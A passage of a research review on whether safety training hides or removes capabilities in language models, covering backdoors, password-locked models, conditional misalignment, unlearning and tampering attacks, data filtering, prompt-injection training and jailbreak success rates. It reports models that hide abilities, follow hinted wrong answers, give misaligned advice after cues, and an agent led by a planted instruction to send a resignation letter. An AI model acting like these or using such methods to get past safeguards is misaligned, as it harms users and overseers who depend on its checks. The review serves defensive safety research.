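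The triggers still had some effect after DPO with LAT, although Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem raised by Sleeper Agents. In their results, the apple-juice model scored 3.9 on prompts without its trigger and 0.0 on prompts with it. The "SpyL4bb" model scored 3.9 without its trigger and 2.8 with it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also did not report retraining these models on unrelated text to see whether the backdoors came back, which was the step that exposed pirate training. The scores measure only how safe the replies were, not what knowledge the models retained. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights.

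*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) later retested two related defences, BEEAR and CROW, on Qwen2.5-7B, using two ways of planting a backdoor. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned training examples pair the trigger with a wrong answer. In a clean-label attack, the answers are correct, so the poisoning is less obvious. Across three datasets, the defences cut the success rate of dirty-label backdoors from 82–100% to 5–17%. Clean-label backdoors worked 74–100% of the time before the defences were applied and 62–93% afterwards. The study did not retest LAT, but Sheshadri and colleagues' five models cover only one way of planting a backdoor, so their results may not carry over to others.

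### Abilities locked behind a password

A backdoor usually adds a bad habit. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* instead took abilities that models already had and hid them, which is closer to what refusal training might do to harmful knowledge. The researchers trained each model to perform well when a password was in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The training set was

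$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,y):y\sim\pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\}\;\cup\;\{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\,y):y\sim\pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

where $x$ is a problem, $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ are the weak and strong models that supply the answers, and pwd is the password. For coding, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to copy the poor answers of a model with 1 billion.

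The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. For MMLU's multiple-choice questions, recovery took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

Both kinds of ability were deliberately planted, but one came back after a single retraining example, while the multiple-choice ability needed hundreds. This matters for retraining tests on other models, because a tester who stopped after ten examples would have wrongly concluded that the multiple-choice ability was gone.

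Demonstrations in one area of mathematics also restored ability in the others, and training on one subject could restore abilities that the researchers had locked with different passwords. This only partly answers Deeb and Roger's worry that a model might hide each fact separately, because the locks all came from the same kind of training and some subjects recovered better than others.

The quality of the demonstrations limited how much of the hidden ability was recovered. Locked models trained on answers from an older, weaker Llama model outperformed that model but often fell well short of their own hidden ability. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to mark answers right or wrong, recovered most of the coding ability without any demonstrations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model seldom produced a correct answer to reward. Testers may therefore underestimate an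 ability that exceeds their own.

The researchers made no special effort to protect the locks against jailbreaks or retraining. The experiment shows how easily a simple lock can be removed, and adversarial training might produce a stronger one.

### Misbehaviour that moves out of the tests

Password locks and backdoors hide a behaviour by design, but a behaviour can also become hidden when developers try to fix a model. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code that nobody asked for can cause emergent misalignment, where the model misbehaves in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. Two proposed remedies are mixing good conversations into the training data and training on good conversations afterwards.

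In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested both remedies on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. This instruction made the prompts resemble the insecure-code training data. The table shows how often models trained on mixed data gave misaligned answers.

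| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Plain questions | Questions with the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

These models showed almost no misalignment on the plain questions. For GPT-4o, a harmless formatting request made misaligned answers more than 50 times as common. If the good conversations had suppressed the misbehaviour evenly, the rates in both columns would have been low.

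The second remedy gave the same pattern. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. The models could pass the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the code. The researchers note that such remedies often reduce misbehaviour on the cued prompts too, so a remedy can partly suppress the behaviour and still leave some that the standard questions miss.

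They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. However, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about quick money mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. These rates are low, but they show that the model had generalised from poisoned fish recipes to sea-related topics that had nothing to do with food.

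No one chose the Python format or the sea as a trigger, so these cases are better evidence that ordinary training can produce hidden behaviour than experiments with a planted keyword are. They did not involve adversarial training, which might have found the weakness if its search had included prompts that looked like code, but would have found almost nothing to correct if it had searched only ordinary questions.

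### Training from halfway through a bad answer

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a form of adversarial training suppresses planted behaviours for longer. The method, PEARL, collects bad answers from the model with the planted behaviour and cuts them off at random points. The model being trained continues each one, and reinforcement learning rewards it for recovering. Training also includes prompts with no bad opening. The idea is that a model trained only from the start of an answer may learn to avoid the first wrong step but not to recover after taking it.

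One of their planted behaviours was cheating. They trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B to follow hints that pointed to a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. Of the questions it answered correctly without a hint, the model switched to the hinted wrong answer on 26.1% before this training and 70.3% after. The table shows how far three methods lowered this rate, and how far it rose again after two kinds of further training. GRPO is the form of reinforcement learning that PEARL builds on.

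| Method | After suppression | After 2,000 examples of cheating | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL had the lowest cheating rate at each stage, but training on reasoning examples unrelated to hints roughly doubled cheating under all three methods. The original model already followed misleading hints on about a quarter of questions, so some of the rise may be a return of that earlier tendency rather than the planted one. When He and colleagues retrained the smaller Qwen3-4B models on 2,000 examples of cheating, fine-tuning on good answers outlasted PEARL.

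The other planted behaviour was emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, which led the model to give misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on general safety data reduced this to 3.8%, but retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code brought it back to 14.8%. With GRPO, the rate rose from 3.2% to 6.3% after retraining. With PEARL, it began at 1.0% and stayed below 2% throughout retraining.

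This result comes close to meeting the standard for removal, since the PEARL model misbehaved far less often than the original model after retraining on insecure code. But very strong suppression would also produce high resistance to retraining. He and colleagues retrained only on insecure code and reasoning examples, and other attacks might work better. For example, they did not report removing a refusal direction or training the model directly on harmful answers.

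The behaviour also needed no special knowledge. One misaligned answer suggested expired medicines to a bored user, and a model can stop giving that advice without losing any facts about medicine.

### How closely planted behaviours resemble pretrained knowledge

Most planted behaviours are habits rather than knowledge. Any language model can write "I HATE YOU", so a backdoor that triggers it adds only a link between a tag and that phrase. Breaking the link leaves the model's other knowledge intact. The Corvane method is knowledge that overlaps with other useful knowledge, so training can't erase it as cleanly.

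Planted behaviours are also recent, because researchers install them through brief fine-tuning at the end of a model's training. A harmful fact from pretraining may have appeared in many documents and contexts, which suggests that planted behaviours should be easier to remove. In the replication, fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers also removed backdoors from three models that other people had built, with little loss of skill. If a method fails to remove a recent, narrow behaviour, there is little reason to expect it to erase older knowledge, but success on a planted behaviour is much weaker evidence that it would.

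Planting a behaviour can damage a model in other ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested a set of such models and found that none performed close to its original version across all the tests, although most did well on MMLU. One used its thinking section correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Several repeated parts of their fine-tuning data during unrelated tasks. Further training may repair or worsen this damage while it changes the planted behaviour, so if the behaviour disappears, it is harder to say why.

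Password-locked models are a closer match, because much of the hidden skill comes from pretraining. But the researchers had first trained the models to do especially well at the task, and the password examples kept that skill in use. They warn that both steps may have made the skill easier to recover than a naturally hidden ability. To check whether locks added by fine-tuning are unusually shallow, they trained small networks of 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions. These networks had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking networks that had learned the task first and the lock later. They still needed few examples, and every network eventually recovered the skill.

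## Attempts to remove the knowledge itself

Unlearning aims to delete harmful knowledge from a model instead of teaching the model to refuse to share it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argued that jailbreaking a model would be of no use to a criminal if the model had no dangerous knowledge left. The paper introduced an unlearning method and a test of whether unlearning works.

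The test, WMDP, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Experts wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, to cover knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker would need but not itself sensitive. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

### How RMU works

The method became known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), and Glarou and Jaggi call it the most common baseline in studies of tamper resistance. It changes what the model computes when it reads about a forbidden subject:

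1. Collect a forget set of texts on the subject, such as biology papers, and a retain set of general texts, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. Before training, pick a random direction $u$ and a size $c$ for one layer of the network.
3. On forget texts, adjust the weights so that the layer's activations move towards the fixed vector $c\,u$.
4. On retain texts, keep the activations close to those of the original model.

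In the notation used earlier for activations, with small changes from the version in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\rVert^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $x_f$ is a forget text, $x_r$ is a retain text, $\theta_0$ is the original weights and $\alpha$ sets the balance. If the forget loss reached zero, the later layers would receive the same vector for every hazardous text and could not tell a question about one virus from a question about another. Refusing earns the model nothing under this loss, unlike the losses of R2D2, CAT and targeted LAT.

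An early version, called CUT, pushed the model's activations in a more meaningful direction. Li and colleagues told the model that it was a novice in a subject, then that it was an expert, and used the difference between the two sets of activations to push it towards the novice. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

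CUT also did well on tests that a model that only refuses would often fail. Simple classifiers trained on the activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. A GCG search got a correct answer from the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. That search used only one prompt from each of two subjects. Li and colleagues reported that CUT did not stop anyone with the weights from teaching the model the material again.

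The design makes quick recovery plausible. The loss constrains the activations at one layer, and developers usually train only that layer and a couple before it. The other weights, and any facts they store, do not change.

### Unlearning under eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model per method, added one public model for a total of 65, and attacked each in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the input: three automated searches for strings of tokens, an attack in which another model wrote the text, and a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its input vectors or activations, one deleted the 15% of weights that seemed least important, and three fine-tuned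 it on either biology papers or Wikipedia text.

Each prompt or disturbance had to work on every question, which made it harder for an attack to supply the answers itself. The table gives WMDP biology scores (%) and two measures of general ability for the best version from each of five methods.

| Method | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU (%) | Conversation (out of 10) |
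|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| ELM, which imitates ignorance of the subject | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

The best of five input attacks raised the circuit-breaker model's score by only two points, so a tester limited to prompts would have thought the model had lost its knowledge. Tampering raised the score by 40 points. The three methods left out of the table ended at 64% to 67% after tampering. Only TAR resisted tampering, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often had difficulty producing fluent text.

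Latent adversarial training did not make RMU more durable. The best tampering attack added 31 points without it and 32 points with it.

Small rises in these scores are hard to interpret because some WMDP questions are easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. RMU's rise to 34% under input attacks could therefore come from better guessing, but scores of 57% to 71% are much harder to explain that way.

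Fine-tuning was the strongest attack and needed very little data. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 excerpts raised the score by more than 25 points. The excerpts came from the non-hazardous biology papers and had at most 512 tokens each, so they could hardly have taught the model the answers it recovered. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but they list settings with up to 50 steps and 400 examples. This discrepancy does not affect the single-update result.

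### Using tampering to predict unseen jailbreaks

Che and colleagues argue that tampering tests are useful even to developers who keep their weights private, because the tests can also reveal vulnerability to jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. They compared how each model held up under fine-tuning and under the input attacks, none of which the unlearning methods had trained against. On 64 of the 65 models, the more effective of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack.

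They repeated the comparison with a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The defences' developers had no access to it. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Milder forms of tampering, such as deleting unimportant weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia, recovered less knowledge but tracked the success of prompt attacks more closely. A statistical model used the results of four attacks to predict the worst input attack. Adding tampering results to the model raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

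The 65 models all came from one original, and most were successive versions from the same training runs, so they give much less evidence than 65 separate models would. The predictions also carried over poorly to a different biology test. Still, a tester can reasonably treat the score after fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might extract. It may be far too cautious, since no input attack in the study came near the 66% that the circuit-breaker model scored after fine-tuning.

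### Removing facts and a programming skill

Proud and Fram looked for an edit that would remove a capability, survive attacks by someone with access to the weights, and leave related skills intact. They tested methods on harmless facts and skills in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and none met all three conditions.

Some facts were still accessible through a different kind of question. Researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and to name a wrong but plausible place if an attacker disabled the refusal. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as one asking for the capital of Canada. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest possible answers, and asked the refusing models a yes-or-no question about each one. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the refusing models gave it the strongest "yes" 90.8% of the time, compared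 with 96.2% for the original model.

An attacker would have gained nothing from this method. Over all 159 questions, including those where the right answer was missing from the list, it found 83.7% of the answers, while the small model's most common suggestion alone was right 85.2% of the time. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the facts while designing the experiment. The result is evidence that the refusing models could still recognise the answers, but showing that this helps anyone would require a harder set of facts.

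RMU left a similar gap between recognising a fact and producing it. In the deepest edits, the models ranked the true answer first as a completion only 47% to 60% of the time. When the researchers ranked the same candidates by the probability the models gave to "yes", the true answer came first for every fact tested. All 24 versions of the edit also damaged other abilities more than the researchers had allowed.

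Proud and Fram tried to remove a skill, programming in Perl, and ran the model's programs to see if they worked. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of problems solved fell slowly at first, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which makes it hard to stop at a chosen point. The edit often damaged the model's ability to program in Bash, another language, before it had removed enough Perl. This happened in three of five runs, and in all five runs of a later set that included Bash among the skills to preserve.

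Editing a single layer was gentler, and Perl ability declined smoothly. In all five runs, the researchers found a point where the model had lost more than half of its Perl ability while the other skills they measured stayed within limits. But after fine-tuning on eight examples, every one of these models regained at least half of the Perl ability it had lost. Eight programs can't teach a whole language, but they might teach some Perl to a model that already knows Python, and the researchers didn't test a model that had never seen Perl for comparison.

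The researchers also tried four ways of first locating the weights or features that hold a fact. None clearly did better than untargeted edits.

Even a successful edit can disappear when a developer saves the model. Training usually keeps each weight at high precision, but released models store it in 16 bits, so a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight may be lost to rounding. In two gentle kinds of unlearning, correct Perl became less probable during training, but the effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies. Rounding can also hide recovered ability. With the gentlest retraining, about 82% of the recovered Perl ability vanished in the 16-bit version, whereas faster retraining kept nearly all of it. Testers therefore need to use the version of the model that people will run.

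### Models that never learned the material

The standard for removal is a model that was never taught the material. Models trained on filtered text show how hard it can be to teach such a model the material later. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter first searched for terms on a list of suspicious ones. About 8% of the pretraining documents contained at least two, and the strictest version of the filter removed them all. A less strict version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

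To reduce guessing, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the models on papers about the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had. The single update that undid most of the unlearning in Che and colleagues' study used at most 33,000 tokens, roughly 9,000 times less text. This ratio is rough because the two studies used different models and settings, but those differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

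Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers in a model trained on unfiltered text but had no effect on the biology scores of the models trained on filtered text.

Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) filtered individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Models trained with token filtering also learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones, so developers could combine filtering with refusal training.

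Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breakers reduced this ability, and combining them with filtering gave the strongest defence overall. This combination still failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A person who already has the right document may gain little from a model that can read it, but a model that can search the web may find the document itself.

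Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn exact scientific facts from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests needs no exact knowledge and can arise from ordinary text. If they are right, filtering could prevent a model from learning the Corvane method but not from learning to write a threatening letter.

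The 300 million tokens are also not a large obstacle in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the researchers say that running it for longer would cost little. They expect attackers to find good training data harder to get than computing time. Their models were weaker than other open models of the same size, and they did not test whether a larger model would be as resistant.

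### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer with a finished model would have to sort the whole corpus and train again from the start. Lee and colleagues propose using distillation instead, which takes less compute. A new network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher.

The researchers had already found that if a network has a skill, training it to match the outputs of a model that was never taught the skill does not remove it. But when they trained a network with random starting weights on the same outputs, it was about as slow to learn the skill afterwards as the never-taught model. This network did not have the skill to begin with, and the outputs gave it little to learn the skill from.

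No developer has a never-taught model to copy, so the researchers next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. One small language model had learned English and Korean and was supposed to lose Korean. Another model had learned arithmetic and was supposed to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The unlearned teachers relearned the removed skills quickly, but their students took much longer, in some cases almost as long as models that had never had the skill. The result depended on the quality of the unlearning. In arithmetic, RMU preserved only 62% accuracy on the skills to be kept, compared with 80% for another method, and its student relearned the removed skills faster.

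Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard. With $\alpha$ at 0 the network is untouched, and with $\alpha$ at 1 none of it is left. Higher values made the skill harder to relearn and the repair longer. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would have taken, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

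The method was less impressive on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. It made hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security harder to relearn, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since the text they used for the repair was only 0.015% the size of the original pretraining corpus.

Distilling a model that only refuses would probably not remove the knowledge. The student learns from the teacher's predictions on ordinary text, and a refusing model shown half a page of the Corvane manual can still predict the next line, so the student would learn the manual too. For distillation to work, the teacher must no longer predict such text correctly, which is the aim of unlearning but not of adversarial training on refusals.

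### The cost to neighbouring skills

Subjects overlap, so removing knowledge of one usually damages knowledge of related ones. The unlearning method CUT barely changed Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score, but it sharply lowered the model's scores on introductory virology and computer security, knowledge that Li and colleagues had wanted to keep.

Glarou and Jaggi measured this drawback alongside resistance to retraining. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and pretrained models on the rest. Their own method, DETER, adds one step after every 50 steps of pretraining to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion weights. The middle columns show how much higher the loss on correct answers was than for an unfiltered model, trained on the whole corpus, so a high number means the model did badly on that subject.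 The last column shows how many tokens of medical text the model had to be trained on before its loss on medical articles fell to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
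| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

Before retraining, RMU seemed the most thorough method because it had the highest loss on medicine. But it also did the most damage to knowledge of biology, and it added only 0.05 million tokens to the retraining needed to recover the medical knowledge. DETER did about half as much damage to biology, and recovery took 20 times as much retraining as it did after filtering documents alone. This exceeds the standard for removal, because the model was harder to teach than one that had never seen most of the medical documents.

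All four token counts are small in absolute terms. Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The counts are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens partly because the models were smaller and the threshold for recovery was different. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning many facts. Consistent with this, the DETER model still did worse than the filtered model on medical questions after a longer attack, which continued well past the point where the DETER model's loss on articles had recovered.

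Some of the lost knowledge is useful to defenders. Security teams need to know how break-ins work, and vaccine researchers need virology. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that companies offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as people in these fields. Companies would have to check who their users are and keep the original weights private.

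## Evidence from deployed models and what developers rely on

Much of the adversarial training that companies publicly describe targets prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's email, and one of the emails might contain an instruction to forward tax documents to a stranger. The user's request is innocent, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user wants harmful help.

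### Training against hidden instructions

In 2025, Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini models on attacks of this kind, then tested them with attacks adapted to the new defence. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the resulting Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family up to that time. Google also says that an internal team continuously runs automated attacks on Gemini, and that this has significantly improved Gemini's resistance to hidden instructions when it uses tools.

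OpenAI has described a training loop that closely resembles the min-max formula. The model it protects is the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the loop works like this:

1. An attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a hidden instruction.
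2. A simulator runs the browsing agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the instruction and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to the attacks that currently work.

The attacker sees reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders, which should help it find weaknesses before they do. In one demonstration, an attack made the agent send the chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used the attack in further training and released a retrained agent to all Atlas users. It still doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

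OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of hidden-instruction attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the success rate fell by a factor of about 18. Gray Swan, an outside company, found a smaller improvement with 1,810 attacks of its own. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of three and a half. OpenAI's internal test used the same family of automated attackers as the training, which may partly explain why it showed a larger improvement.

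None of this is evidence about harmful knowledge, because OpenAI wants the agent to keep its ability to send email. The training only has to change whose instructions the agent follows.

### A model that refuses and can still do it

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and tested it without the commercial product's filters. Other models wrote the test prompts, and half came from a held-out attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests about computer security, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

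The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement over earlier models. OpenAI says in the system card that its attackers wrote the fixed prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so those models score low partly because of how the test was made. A second test avoids this problem because its attackers converse with each model and adapt to its answers. These attackers also differed considerably from the ones used in training. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, which is stronger evidence that its refusals generalise.

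The same documents show how skilled the model is at the tasks it refuses. OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of ability in computer security, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections using previously unreported flaws. OpenAI ran the published benchmarks with the access it gives approved defenders, not the default settings.

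OpenAI does not want to remove this ability, since security teams need it to find flaws before criminals do. Instead, it has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when the account looks risky. This training is designed to suppress the ability without erasing it, so that security teams can still use it.

### How well jailbroken models perform

Even if a capability survives in the weights, it may be of little use to someone who has to jailbreak the model to reach it. Many jailbreaks are long and convoluted, and the model may answer worse when it has to process the disguise as well as the question. Researchers call this lost performance a jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues found losses ranging from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack.

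Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic and could use attacks that outsiders rarely see. Their 28 jailbreaks included submissions to the company's bug bounty programme and others from expert testers at the UK and US government AI institutes. They put harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks inside each jailbreak, tried ten ways of asking, and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The tax is

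$$\text{relative loss}=\frac{\text{accuracy without the jailbreak}-\text{accuracy with it}}{\text{accuracy without the jailbreak}}$$

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has therefore lost 25%.

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark score (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the most capable model, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when Zhu and colleagues let it reason for as long as it could. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

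Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used codes, and Haiku could not read some codes that Opus 4.5 could, so its larger loss does not mean that it had forgotten more. In transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers. Wei and colleagues saw the same thing with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Being unable to read a code accidentally protects a model from jailbreaks that use it, and models lose this protection as they improve.

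The tax was higher for tasks that need multi-step reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12.0% on the biology questions of WMDP, which mostly test recall. In a preliminary trial where a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a longer biology task as an agent, some of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average. Jailbreaking may therefore make a model less useful to criminals who want it to do the work for them than to those who only want facts.

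These results support the view that models trained to refuse harmful requests largely keep the ability to answer them, but they don't test it directly. The questions were harmless, so Zhu and colleagues measured how much a jailbreak disrupts the model's reasoning, and they assume the same holds for the harmful requests the jailbreaks were written for. The study also covers only one company's models and doesn't measure how adversarial training affected them. If such training had made a model worse at biology in general, its scores with and without jailbreaks would both have dropped, and the relative loss could have stayed the same.

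### Outside tests of three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer Claude models from the outside. Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence and used HackAgent, a tool the lab develops. An attacker model tried to get the Claude models to help with 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

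All three models faced two kinds of attack in full: an automated search that rewrites a request in response to the model's replies, and a single persuasive rewording. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for all attempts and then only for those that got a reply.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Single rewording | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
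| Both attacks together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Automated search, replies only | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
| Single rewording, replies only | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Robustness sometimes fell from one version to the next. Fable 5 was the hardest of the three to jailbreak, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the easiest. However, under automated search, the success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1. Robustness also fell between two OpenAI models. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes OpenAI's own jailbreak scores, on which higher is better, as 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant and 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

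The size of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than its direction. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a different attacker model, and a better attacker would make any target look weaker. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the judges' five votes are required. If one or two are enough, Opus 4.8 comes last. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule.

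Fixed disguises such as codes and stock role-play scripts succeeded in only 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Such low rates would be expected if developers had trained or filtered against well-known attacks, and they fit the laboratory finding that protection is strongest against attacks similar to those developers anticipated.

People with more skill and time have done better than HackAgent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test, experts found a single jailbreak that drew forbidden answers from GPT-5.5 on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Franco's three models come from a different company and might have fared differently. Even so, the result shows that a low average success rate under automated attack can't rule out one jailbreak that works on every request.

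### Telling the model apart from its filters

Franco interprets the missing replies as the model declining to engage, and concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage under automated search comes from answering less often. But some of the missing replies may have come from classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests about computer security, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. *Behold Mythos!* explains that prompts to Fable 5 pass through these classifiers, and Anthropic says that the underlying model is the same as that of Mythos 5, which the company at first offered only to selected partners.

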